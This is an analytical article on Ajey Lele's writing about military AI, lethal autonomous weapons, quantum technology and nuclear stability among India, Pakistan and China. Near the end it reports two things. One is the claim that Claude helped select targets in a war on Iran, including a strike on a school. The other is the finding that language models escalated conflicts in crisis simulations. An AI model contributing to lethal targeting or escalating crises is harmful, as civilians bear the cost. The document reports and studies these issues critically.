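# Ajey Lele on military AI and strategic stability in South Asia

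## Ajey Lele's career and books on military technology

Ajey Lele is an Indian defence analyst and retired air force officer who writes about space security, weapons of mass destruction and new military technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). He is Deputy Director General of the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a think tank in New Delhi. India has two nuclear-armed rivals, Pakistan and China. In much of his work, Lele asks what a new technology would do for India's armed forces and whether states could agree to limit it.

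Lele holds a master's degree in physics from Pune University, and master's and MPhil degrees in defence and strategic studies from Madras University. He began his career as an Indian Air Force officer and retired early, as a group captain, to pursue academic work. His doctorate is from the School of International Studies at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. By 2019 he was a senior fellow at MP-IDSA and head of its Centre on Strategic Technologies. The institute's profile *Ajey Lele* lists ten books he wrote and eight he edited, several of them on space. He also writes often for the press. In February and March 2026 the institute announced seven of his articles, on subjects from AI governance to data centres in orbit.

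In 2013 Lele received the K. Subrahmanyam Award for strategic and security studies. MP-IDSA appoints the jury, according to its *K.Subrahmanyam Award*, so the prize is evidence of his standing among Indian defence scholars but not an independent assessment of his books. The institute is formally autonomous, but the Ministry of Defence funds it and the defence minister has served as its president. A. K. Antony held both posts when he presented the institute's awards in 2011, according to MP-IDSA's *Prof. Srinath Raghavan Wins K. Subrahmanyam Award 2011 at 47th IDSAFoundation Day* (2011). Lele was among the scholars honoured that day for a journal article. He writes from a post close to the ministry, but the institute's notices of his articles carry a disclaimer that the views are personal and do not reflect those of MP-IDSA or the Indian government.

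### Deterrence and strategic stability

Deterrence and strategic stability are recurring ideas in Lele's field. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect failure or unacceptable harm. Between nuclear powers it depends mostly on the threat of harm, so each side must believe that enough of the other's weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. Strategic stability means that nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons.

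A technology can strengthen deterrence and still damage strategic stability. Suppose India built an AI system that combined satellite and drone images well enough to find Pakistan's mobile missile launchers. Even if India wanted the system only to discourage an attack, Pakistan's commanders could no longer count on their launchers surviving the first day of a war. They would have reason to build more launchers before a crisis and to fire early if one began.

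Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke*, disputes the common assumption that new military technologies threaten stability. Some uses may strengthen defences or ease the "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbour feel less safe. Nelson thinks this is more likely when a technology spreads alongside arms control that limits the qualities of weapons rather than their quantities. Such an agreement might restrict what a missile can do, whereas older treaties capped how many missiles a state could own.

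### Robots under human control

Lele's first book on military technology, *Strategic Technologies for the Military* (2009), covers five technologies: near-space craft, which fly above ordinary air traffic but below orbit; robotics; directed energy weapons such as lasers; nanotechnology; and biotechnology. Another chapter covers cognitive technology and "ambient intelligence", surroundings fitted with sensors and computers that respond to the people in them. AI has no chapter of its own. Lele begins with research in developed countries, then turns to India and a few developing countries, and ends with recommendations for Indian policy-makers and commanders.

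Organiser's *Strategic Technologies for the Military* (2010), a short review of the book in an Indian weekly, quotes Lele's expectation that future battles will rely on stand-off weapons, fired from beyond the enemy's reach, and on "virtual presence technology", with robots in a major role. According to the book, armies at the time used human-controlled robots, essentially to search for landmines.

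A fuller version of the argument survives in a summary of a paper presented at a seminar at the institute on 17 April 2009. The summary, MP-IDSA's *Military Robots* (2009), does not name the presenter, but the paper shares its title with Lele's chapter and several phrases match the book, so it was very probably his. According to the paper, existing robots were not autonomous and still depended on human control, and more automation would reduce the burden and risk for soldiers. It also suggested that robotic animals might in time replace the mules that carry supplies for India's mountain divisions. Countermeasures such as jamming or high-energy microwaves were to be expected, though it was too early to speak of these with conviction.

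The passage on killing matters most for Lele's later work. The paper predicted that as robots became more autonomous, people would ask who is morally responsible when one kills a person, and that armies should logically refrain from giving robots the authority to kill. It also cited the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human. This appeal to Asimov is weaker than the argument from responsibility, because his law would rule out every armed robot, even one that fires only on a soldier's command, while the paper objected only to robots that decide for themselves. The paper also did not say how much human control is enough, which became the central question once governments began to discuss autonomous weapons under a UN convention in 2014.

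The discussants wanted a "progress audit" of what the technology had achieved, since unmanned systems were "exciting our imagination", and they reminded the presenter that resources would always be a constraint. One comment was that further development of the technology could easily trigger a war, a point about stability that went beyond the paper's own argument.

### Disruptive technology

The word "disruptive" came into military writing from business studies. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Introduction to emerging and disruptive technologies basic concepts* refers readers to Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*. In Christensen's account, a disruptive product is cheaper or simpler than established products but at first does worse on the measures existing customers care about, then improves until it displaces the established products. Defence analysts usually use the word more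 loosely, for a technology that displaces existing weapons or ways of fighting instead of only improving them.

Lele devotes the first two of fourteen chapters in *Disruptive Technologies for the Militaries and Security* (2019) to the concept of disruptive technology. According to the contents listed in a library catalogue, the first chapter covers theories of technology, then the "S-curve" of innovation, then how disruption differs from innovation. The S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. Ordinary innovation moves a technology up its curve, while disruption is usually understood as the start of a new curve that makes the old one matter less.

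The second chapter applies the idea to defence, with tanks and transport systems as its cases. Tanks are a good test because a definition of disruption based only on the machine would leave out much of what made them effective. The British tanks of 1916 could cross trenches but broke down constantly, and they did not decide their first battles. In 1940 German armoured divisions helped to defeat France within weeks, although the French had plenty of good tanks. Much of the difference lay in radios, organisation and tactics.

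That history fits Lele's main thesis in the book that technology alone cannot win a war or a campaign, but technological superiority always gives a military an advantage. It also has "great deterrent value" and so can sometimes help avoid wars. Lele therefore argues that armed forces should ask what strategic use each new technology has, where it fits among their existing forces, and what it could add. They may also have to change their doctrine, the principles by which they plan and fight, before the technology gives them any real advantage.

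Lele's general thesis, that superiority deters and so can prevent war, needs more conditions than this because it covers only the favourable case. Superiority deters only an opponent who knows of it and believes in it. A state can parade a missile, but it can't easily show a rival how good its targeting software is without helping the rival to defeat it. Superiority can also frighten an opponent into acting first, as in the case of the missile launchers. Lele was aware of the difficulty, at least for hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. His chapter on them has a section on "The Deterrence Dilemma", which includes a part on nuclear rivalries.

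The chapter on AI begins with categories of AI and its main techniques, then takes up five military applications:

- C4ISR, the military's abbreviation for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- robotics
- lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them
- virtual reality
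- cybersecurity

The book treats AI as a general aid to armed forces, with weapons that choose their own targets (lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS) as one use among several. The University of Patras library lists different contents for the book, with sixteen entries and a separate chapter on LAWS. That list probably reflects an earlier plan, because the French defence ministry library's record of the printed volume matches the more detailed contents list, in which LAWS are a section of the AI chapter. Lele made his case on LAWS at greater length in a journal article the same year.

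The technologies in the book may not all be disruptive. Besides AI and hypersonic weapons, Lele includes new materials, 3D printing, renewable energy, genomics, cloud computing and blockchain. A lighter armour plate or a spare part printed at the front improves an army without displacing anything. *Disruptive technologies in current and future warfare definition and depiction*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, lists only five domains: big data, AI, nanoengineering together with quantum sensing and transmission, biotechnology, and unmanned vehicles. It also distinguishes emerging technologies, which are still under development, from "radical leveling technologies" such as cheap drones, which let a weaker force challenge a stronger one. This distinction matters for Lele's thesis because a lead in technology is worth less, and deters less, if cheap drones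 have this effect.

Another difficulty is that "disruptive" is often a prediction. *Disruptive Technologies for Security and Defence* (2023) offers a framework for studying how people portray emerging technologies as disruptive. It covers temporality (when the change is supposed to arrive), performativity (what effects the talk of disruption itself has) and imagination (what kind of future people picture). For example, a defence ministry may fund a technology because it hears that the technology will transform war, and its rivals may follow. Lele says he is less concerned with extrapolating the future of technology than with understanding the idea of disruption, which is some protection against hype. But most of these technologies had not seen serious combat when he listed them, so calling them disruptive still involved forecasting.

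The final chapter covers disarmament, arms control and arms races. According to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning, Cold War arms control concepts are very hard to apply to most emerging technologies. Inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they could count missile silos and bombers. Engineers can copy algorithms in seconds, and many also have civilian uses.

### Quantum technology and its combination with AI

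In *Quantum Technologies and Military Strategy* (2021), Lele gives a chapter each to four quantum technologies, which exploit the behaviour of individual particles such as electrons and atoms. Quantum computers could solve certain problems far faster than ordinary machines, including those on which much current encryption relies. Quantum cryptography shares secret keys in a way that reveals eavesdropping. Quantum communications carry quantum signals between distant points, and a quantum internet would join many quantum devices in a network. The obvious military uses are breaking an enemy's codes and protecting one's own messages. Lele also considers what weapons based on quantum technology might look like and a possible arms race, especially between the United States and China.

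He concludes that the usefulness of these technologies for defence is becoming clearer and that they are likely to change the nature of warfare. *Quantum Technology for Defence*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, is more restrained. It predicts that quantum technology will improve the sensing, communication and computing that armed forces already have, but will not bring fundamentally new weapons as nuclear physics did. It adds that most of the work is still fundamental research.

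Later evidence favours the restrained view, though it does not make the subject less important. *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that quantum sensors are closer to field use than other quantum technologies. Armed forces are already testing them for surveillance and for navigation where satellite signals fail. None of Lele's four technology chapters is about sensing. The book's longest chapter covers global investments, though spending is a poor guide to which device will work first. It runs to 40 pages, compared with 27 on military relevance.

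Sensing also affects nuclear stability more directly. SIPRI lists detecting underwater objects among the benefits of sensing. India keeps part of its nuclear force on submarines because they are hard to find. A sensor that made them easier to find would weaken India's confidence that it could retaliate, even if the sensor only improved on an existing instrument.

Lele has written little about combining quantum technology with AI. He treats the two in separate books, and neither the summary nor the chapter titles of his 2021 book on quantum technology mention AI. In his 2022 article, *Indo-Israel Quantum Technology Collaboration with Military Focus*, he urges India's defence establishment to use its available resources so that the armed forces benefit from the "quantum revolution".

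Others have since written about combining AI with quantum technology. CLAWS's *Leveraging AI ML with Quantum Computing Indias Roadmap and Defence Strategies* (2025), from an Indian army think tank, classifies defence uses of integrated AI and quantum systems by their operational value and maturity. One possible use is navigation. An aircraft without satellite signals can work out where it is by measuring local variations in gravity or the earth's magnetic field and comparing them with a map of known anomalies. Quantum sensors supply the measurements, and machine learning could help to separate the signal from noise and match it to the map. SIPRI notes that such systems depend heavily on these maps, which are becoming strategic assets themselves. Quantum computers could also speed up the training or running of AI models, but only once they are more capable.

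India has moved some way towards what Lele asked for. CLAWS reports that the Defence Research and Development Organisation, the defence ministry's research agency, has opened quantum research centres that can test secure links between command posts, as well as sensors for ships and aircraft. The agency still has to work with the armed services, procurement bodies and industry to turn prototypes into equipment. According to Tech Observer's *India outlines quantum technology strategy for army navy and air force*, a new framework for the three services sets milestones for development, testing and deployment, and is meant to keep the services from duplicating one another's work.

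### The method and its critics

All three books follow much the same order. Lele surveys a technology and the countries that invest in it, asks what it would add to existing forces, and then considers what changes it requires in doctrine or arms control. This order suits defence ministry readers, who must decide what to buy and how to use it. It also keeps him from treating a laboratory result as a military capability, as when the 2009 seminar paper set robots that find mines beside forecasts of robotic armies.

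Published criticism of the books is scarce. Organiser recommended the first book to military analysts and arms manufacturers and raised no objection to it. The seminar discussants' call for a progress audit remains the most useful comment because it also applies to the later books. A survey of a dozen technologies can report what each is supposed to do, but it has little room to check how well each performs.

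Giving each technology its own chapter also makes it harder to see how several of them act together. INSS describes its five domains as interrelated, and in 2009 Lele grouped some of his subjects under the heading "emerging and converging technologies". But the 2019 book covers hypersonic missiles in chapter 3, AI in chapter 8 and big data in chapter 9. A Pakistani planner worried about the survival of mobile launchers would have to consider together the data that reveals a launcher, the software that recognises it and the missile that arrives before the launcher can move.

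## Autonomous weapons and their regulation

Lele's fullest treatment of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) is *Debating Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), a twenty-page article in MP-IDSA's *Journal of Defence Studies*. In it, Lele classifies these weapons, argues that most are defensive, and calls for international rules. By 2026 he wanted India to press for a binding framework on AI in general.

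### Definition and classification

Lele uses a definition from a 2017 UN paper by Neil Davison, under which a weapon system is autonomous if it can perform two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it, without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking the target. Autonomy in other tasks does not count, so a drone that takes off, crosses a sea and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses what it attacks.

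Lele doubts that any definition of a *lethal* autonomous weapon can be foolproof, because it is hard to say which actions are lethal. He notes that a cyberattack that opened the gates of a dam could drown many people, though people often call cyberwarfare bloodless. A treaty could avoid this difficulty by leaving out the word "lethal", as Davison's definition does.

Lele then sorts systems into three levels of autonomy. People remotely control tele-operated systems, such as the American Predator and Reaper drones. An automated system, such as the Global Hawk surveillance drone, follows its programme without waiting for commands, though people usually monitor it. A fully autonomous system makes its own operational decisions and can learn from new information. Lele's example is Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne combat system, which can track more than 100 targets and perform every step from detection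 to kill.

Lele's levels do not fit the definition well, because they measure a machine's general independence, whereas the definition depends on who or what decides to attack. Global Hawk carries no weapons, so it neither selects nor attacks targets, and it ranks above the Predator only because it flies itself. Aegis does attack, but Lele also calls it a "dumb" system, which is hard to reconcile with a category of machines that learn.

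He deals with that decision separately, by asking where the human is in relation to the "loop", the cycle from finding a target to firing at it. A human in the loop takes an active part in each decision, a human on the loop can step in and stop an attack, and a human out of the loop only observes. Lele wrote that most autonomous weapons of the time still had a human in the loop, but that the trend was towards humans on the loop. By Davison's definition, however, a weapon that needs a person's approval for every attack is not autonomous. A ban on "autonomous weapons" would therefore cover far more weapons under Lele's looser usage than under the definition he quotes.

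### Benefits and objections

According to Lele, autonomous systems could be "faster, better, cheaper". They might cost a third as much as crewed ones to buy and two-thirds as much to operate. Because they carry no crew, they need no life support, which saves space and weight and allows smaller, stealthier machines with a longer range. They can also enter areas contaminated by nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

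The cost figures deserve caution because Lele's source for these advantages is a 2005 paper from the US Naval War College, and because a drone with a pilot on the ground also saves money by removing the crew. Speed is the advantage specific to autonomy. The guns that form a warship's last line of defence engage missiles within about two miles. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about eleven seconds, so an operator who had to approve every shot would often be too late.

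One of the article's legal objections is based on the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, a task that is difficult even for people. Lele writes that a machine identifies both a battle tank and an old woman in a wheelchair as "bits and bytes", and that existing systems, once activated, have very little ability to change targets or hold their fire. Better sensors and software could weaken this objection. It is weakest for a weapon that attacks only missiles and strongest for one that hunts people in a city, where the law may protect a fighter who is wounded or trying to surrender.

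The objection from accountability would remain even if the machine were very accurate. When a soldier fires, responsibility runs from the soldier to the commander who gave the order. When a machine chooses the target, an error may come from a flaw in the program or from the machine's own processing, and it is unclear whom to blame. Lele quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that armies should not use a weapon if it makes it impossible to identify who is responsible for the casualties. Lele compares the problem to an autonomous car that drove too slowly on a highway, which left it unclear who should get the ticket. Legislators can resolve the car problem by deciding that the owner or the manufacturer pays, and a treaty could likewise hold the commander who launched the weapon responsible. But punishing that commander for an attack nobody could have foreseen would be harder to justify.

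Lele also reports a reply from Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni, who expect morality to "coevolve" with technology as people get used to machines that make life-or-death decisions. Their prediction that people will accept such machines does not show that people would be right to accept them.

### Are autonomous weapons defensive?

Lele's central argument is that fully autonomous weapons are normally defensive. He reasons that no machine can decide why, when, where and how to start a conflict unless someone has programmed it to, so these weapons only respond to threats. Most of the systems he describes are defensive. Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets, the American THAAD system intercepts ballistic missiles, and rapid-fire guns protect ships, but none of them can launch an attack by itself.

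The argument treats two decisions as one. Political leaders decide whether to start a war. Once it has begun, a person or a machine has to decide which vehicle, building or soldier to attack next, and only this second decision matters for the definition in Lele's article. A rifle cannot start a war either, but nobody calls rifles defensive for that reason. Lele also says that once a war begins, every weapon system can be considered offensive. If so, calling a weapon defensive does little to predict how it will behave in war, which is what armies buy it for.

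Loitering munitions are a counterexample. These small aircraft carry a warhead and circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. Israel's Harpy dates from long before Lele's article, and India and China both bought it. Once a commander decides to launch it, the Harpy finds enemy radars by their signals and attacks them without further orders, often to open the way for strike aircraft. It is an autonomous weapon by Davison's definition and an offensive one in any ordinary sense.

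Swarms raise the same problem on a larger scale. Lele describes Perdix, a Pentagon project in which 20 or more drones make collective decisions and rearrange themselves when some drop out. An operator can give an armed swarm a goal but could hardly approve each drone's choice of target in a fast attack.

Lele partly concedes this, writing that some future systems could fire on their own and might then count as offensive. He also expects robots and armed drone swarms to become more effective and usable than missile defences within a few years. But his evidence for the concession is poor. He says that the American ground robots PackBot and SWORDS, which he places in Afghanistan, could decide to open fire by themselves. PackBot was a remote-controlled robot for scouting and bomb disposal, and a soldier fired the gun on SWORDS by remote control. Harpy, which already existed, would have been a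 better example.

Even the claim about starting wars needs qualification, because an armed drone on patrol, authorized to fire at whatever it classifies as a threat, could kill the first soldier in a border crisis without any leader having decided to fight.

A narrower version of Lele's argument is more convincing. Missile defences are easier to accept than other autonomous weapons because they fire at missiles, guard a limited area and have no time to wait for a person. These features reduce the harm from errors without removing it. In 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and killed both crew members. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states limit the types of target autonomous weapons may attack, and where and for how long they may operate. It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or have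 unpredictable effects. Limits like these would be more useful than a distinction between offence and defence, because an inspector or a military lawyer could apply them to a particular weapon without judging who started the war.

### Lele's proposals and India's position

In the article, Lele briefly proposes that states develop norms and principles to guide and constrain research on LAWS and their eventual deployment. Because these weapons are developing quickly, he also calls for an international treaty or multilateral regime to regulate them, or even prohibit them if needed. He does not say what would make a prohibition necessary or which weapons it would cover. Since he expects armed forces to keep such weapons in their arsenals, under effective control, he probably sees prohibition as a last resort.

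India's government prefers non-binding commitments within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2013 the treaty's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts began work in 2017, and an Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired it for its first two years. Lele's article describes the group but does not discuss India's role or position.

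Indian diplomats have argued that a binding treaty is premature while states still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and that humanitarian law already applies. They favour the CCW because the main military powers belong to it and because it balances military and humanitarian needs. In November 2023 India was one of only five states to vote against a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, partly because it did not want a parallel process outside the CCW. Ten years earlier, Pakistan had become the first state to call for a ban on such weapons.

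India's point about definitions has some merit, as the mismatch in Lele's own classification shows. But a state that does not want a treaty can also refuse to agree on a definition, so agreement may never come. Lele treats the lack of a foolproof definition as a difficulty but still calls for a treaty if one proves necessary, which makes him somewhat more open to a treaty than his government.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

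CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a proposal. Before their review conference in November 2026, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that they negotiate a treaty and complete a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries had asked for a faster schedule, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

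The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Early on 21 November the parties agreed to hold further talks and develop rules within two years, but they left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of a binding commitment. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

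The decision suits India's stated preferences, since it keeps the subject within the CCW and commits nobody to a treaty. It also moves towards the norms Lele requested in 2019. According to The News International, some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider a process outside the current framework, where opponents of a treaty could not block one.

The obvious precedent is the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Canada and other states negotiated it outside the CCW after CCW members failed to agree on a ban. India, Pakistan and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way might change behaviour elsewhere, but it would probably not bind India or China, and Pakistan would have little reason to give up such weapons alone.

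### Voluntary norms or binding rules

Lele returned to the question of human control in *Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), a commentary on India's use of AI in defence. He asks whether a person should stay in the loop and directly authorise lethal actions, or whether machines should act without that authorisation. Supporters of human oversight say that machines lack judgement, context and accountability. Others reply that modern war demands speed and endurance, that weapons must work where they cannot communicate with an operator, and that algorithms may make fewer errors than people. Lele does not choose between these views.

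He also leaves out the human on the loop, although in 2019 he expected weapons to move in that direction. Many of the practical difficulties arise with this kind of supervision. For example, a supervisor who has three seconds to cancel an attack and no means of checking the target has little real control. Elsewhere in the commentary, Lele includes loitering munitions among the systems that can function with minimal or no human intervention. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that autonomous weapons are mainly defensive.

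According to Lele, the major powers have mostly taken a "wait-and-see" approach and are reluctant to accept binding rules while the technology is still changing. This describes India's diplomacy fairly well, although he does not apply it to India.

Early in 2026 Lele wrote several articles about the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi that February. They concern AI in general but show how his view of binding rules developed. In January, in MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, he and Meghna Pradhan warned that strict binding frameworks would limit innovation in developing countries and preserve the advantages of rich ones. They also feared that rich states would use "responsible AI" as a cover for denying technology to others. On 15 February, just before the summit, Lele expected norms to develop slowly and voluntarily, according to MP-IDSA's *Ajey Lele's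 Article '4th Artificial Intelligence (AI) summit'* (2026).

His emphasis changed after the summit. In *AI Impact Summit 2026*, published by the Indian news site The Wire, Lele accepts that a voluntary approach was pragmatic for the moment, because an early push for binding law might have driven major players away. But he calls the reliance on voluntary frameworks the "fundamental limitation" of the summit's declaration, which 86 countries signed. He expects the leading AI states and companies to put competitive advantage ahead of ethics and safety, so he thinks only binding rules could reliably secure transparency and penalise misuse. He wants India to steer the debate towards such rules. He also faults the declaration for not addressing LAWS. This criticism is a little harsh, since none of the summit's seven working groups dealt with military AI.

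Neither the January article nor the late February one calls for immediate binding law, but their reasoning is hard to reconcile. In January Lele and Pradhan thought that binding rules would favour the strong, while in February Lele thought that the strong would benefit from having no such rules. Each claim may be right about a different kind of rule. Controls on access to advanced chips or AI models hurt countries that are trying to catch up. Limits on how any army may use autonomous weapons apply to strong and weak alike, provided they do not exempt weapons that the strong already have. India has long complained of such an exemption in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. Lele does not separate the two kinds of rule, but doing so would give India a reason to accept binding limits on weapons while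 resisting them for civilian AI.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Iran war

Lele's most critical article on military AI is *Anthropic and AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published in The Wire in March 2026. It concerns a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, with contracts worth $200 million at stake. Lele writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to lift restrictions on the use of Claude for autonomous targeting and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries.

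American forces reportedly kept using Claude in the war against Iran for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle planning. Lele sees a clear contradiction between Trump's orders and the Pentagon's conduct, but the contradiction is smaller than he suggests because the order he describes allowed six months to phase the technology out. The episode better supports his other point, that AI had become too deeply embedded in military planning to remove quickly.

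Lele finds it "heartening" that Anthropic, a private company, took an ethical stand while, in his view, the United States and Israel ignored international norms. Anthropic's stand was more limited than this praise implies. The Wire article itself reports that the company argued *current* AI was not reliable enough for autonomous targeting, which does not rule out using more reliable systems later. Forever Wars' *America Doesn't Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To*, a commentary on Amodei's public statement, suggests that "hesitations" might be a better word than "objections".

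OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached a deal with the government within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the military would not use ChatGPT for autonomous killing or mass surveillance, the same limits Anthropic had wanted. This puzzles Lele, who suspects some unknown arrangement. Coda Story contradicts Altman, describing the deal as having no ethical guardrails. Another possibility is that the dispute was partly about who sets the limits. Trump had accused Anthropic of trying to make the military follow its terms of service. A government may be willing to promise not to do something and still refuse to let a supplier enforce the promise. Politics may have mattered too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them*, notes that Anthropic had not courted Trump as other technology companies had.

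The article moves from Claude to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and concludes that the era of "Just War" is over. But if people decided on each strike in Iran, Claude's reported role there does not meet the definition of LAWS that Lele used in 2019. The war is better evidence about how much protection a human decision gives. Nonzero's *Iran and the immorality of OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* cites a Washington Post report that Claude helped to select targets. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that one strike killed 120 children at an Iranian school, and that Amodei said he did not know what part Claude had played in it. NRI Affairs reports that he also said this use of Claude did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a person had made the final decision to strike.

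Investigators have not established whether AI contributed to the strike. If it did, the person in the loop did not prevent the deaths, and responsibility is still in dispute. In 2019 Lele assumed that a clear chain of accountability exists whenever a human decides on the target. That chain is weaker if an officer approves a machine's recommendation in seconds without knowing how the machine reached it. People also make fatal errors when the machine's data are sound. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending to attack.

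Lele recommends watchful oversight, rigorous testing and ethical safeguards, but does not say what an officer must know before approving a strike or how much time the officer must have to decide. A rule requiring only a human in the loop would have allowed the USS Vincennes to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

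## Military AI and strategic stability among India, Pakistan and China

Lele has written about AI and strategic stability mostly in passing. He appears to have published no sustained study of how military AI affects the nuclear rivalries among India, Pakistan and China, so any account of his overall position is partly inferred from short pieces on other subjects. Others had begun studying these effects by April 2020, when Topychkanov (2020) collected chapters on India and Pakistan for SIPRI in *Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*.

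### Autonomous weapons as a deterrent

In his 2019 article on LAWS, Lele writes that armed forces see these weapons as useful both in war and for strategic stability. He accepts that some people find them destabilising and that an arms race may follow. But he insists that their deterrent potential "actually exists", and that nobody has yet articulated or advertised it correctly. He thinks it may be premature to place such weapons in the context of existing rivalries, and he does not discuss India's.

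Lele does not explain what this potential consists of. It may be certainty, since an opponent cannot expect a machine to hesitate or to stop fighting when its commanders are dead. That certainty would also make an accident harder to stop. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system, to retaliate with nuclear weapons even after a strike had killed the Soviet leaders. It kept Perimeter secret, which limited the system's value as a deterrent and supports Lele's remark about advertising.

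Lele's own evidence comes from missile defence. In 2017, during a crisis with North Korea, the United States deployed THAAD at Seongju in South Korea. Lele regards THAAD as fully autonomous and says it has been useful in Korea mainly as a deterrent. China objected strongly because the system's radar could in theory collect information inside China. Lele concludes that an autonomous weapon can have "wider strategic ramifications" even when it is defensive.

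China feared that the radar would track its long-range missiles as they climbed and help American defences to tell warheads from decoys. This would worry a nuclear power because missile defences are far more useful to the side that attacks first. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its enemy can intercept 15. If the country fires all of them, 85 get through. If the enemy strikes first and destroys 80, the country has only 20 left to fire and five get through. But the radar would have alarmed China just as much if an officer had approved every interception, so the case is weak evidence about autonomy.

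Lele uses Russia's S-400 air defence system in Syria as an example of deterrence. When the United States attacked the Shayrat airbase in April 2017, it fired 59 Tomahawk cruise missiles instead of using aircraft. Lele thinks this was probably because of the S-400. If he is right, the system changed the method of attack but did not prevent it. He also infers that the S-400 is vulnerable to swarms of missiles and to small, low-flying ones. India agreed to buy the S-400 in October 2018, a few months before his article appeared, but he does not consider how Pakistan might react.

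According to MP-IDSA's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a notice of one of Lele's magazine articles, he thinks AI could emerge as a "new nuclear power" and remake the global order. He seems to mean that AI could determine how states rank, as nuclear weapons once did, since the notice does not mention AI in nuclear forces. The comparison would be much weaker if it were about deterrence, because everyone knows roughly what a nuclear warhead does to a city, while even the owner of an AI system may not know how it will perform against a new enemy.

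Lele's clearest account of instability is in *New START to Expire* (2026), which discusses the last treaty limiting the deployed nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia. He recalls that when an earlier treaty ended in 2009, the two countries lost a transparent way of verifying each other's forces, which raised the risk of misperception. He does not mention AI or South Asia, but the reasoning applies to both. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January and notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but neither arrangement would help Pakistan judge what an Indian targeting system can do.

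### China's military AI

In a reply to a reader's question about China on his institute's website, Lele (2021) wrote that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sees AI as a partnership between human and machine intelligence in which people have the decisive role. China uses "military-civil fusion" to transfer advances in AI between universities, companies and the armed forces. Image recognition, meant to help precision-guided munitions recognise their targets, was one of the most active fields of research. The PLA was also applying AI to new cruise missiles, and its air force had begun to use AI as a simulated opponent in pilot training. Lele added that the PLA was reportedly developing lethal autonomous weapons.

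Most of the technical part has held up. Saalman (2026), in the SIPRI survey *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, lists Chinese military contracts for image analysis, combining data from several sources, and decision-support software. A Chinese company has built an AI wargame simulator called AlphaWar. There is less evidence about particular weapons. Saalman says that AI pattern recognition would improve the precision of the DF-26 missile, which can attack moving ships, but this does not show that China has installed it.

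The Chinese military has also begun working with language models, which Lele did not mention in 2021. Saalman reports that PLA researchers have connected an experimental military AI to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. The PLA uses another model, DeepSeek, for non-combat support. In crisis simulations run outside China, language models have tended to escalate. One explanation is that their training texts contain more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. The models tested are now out of date, so the results are a reason to test current models but only weak evidence of how those would behave.

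Lele's statement that people have the decisive role describes the PLA's stated view, and China's official position has since shifted. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, a Chinese white paper returned to broader wording, human control over "relevant weapon systems", without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman also finds it unclear what China means by human control.

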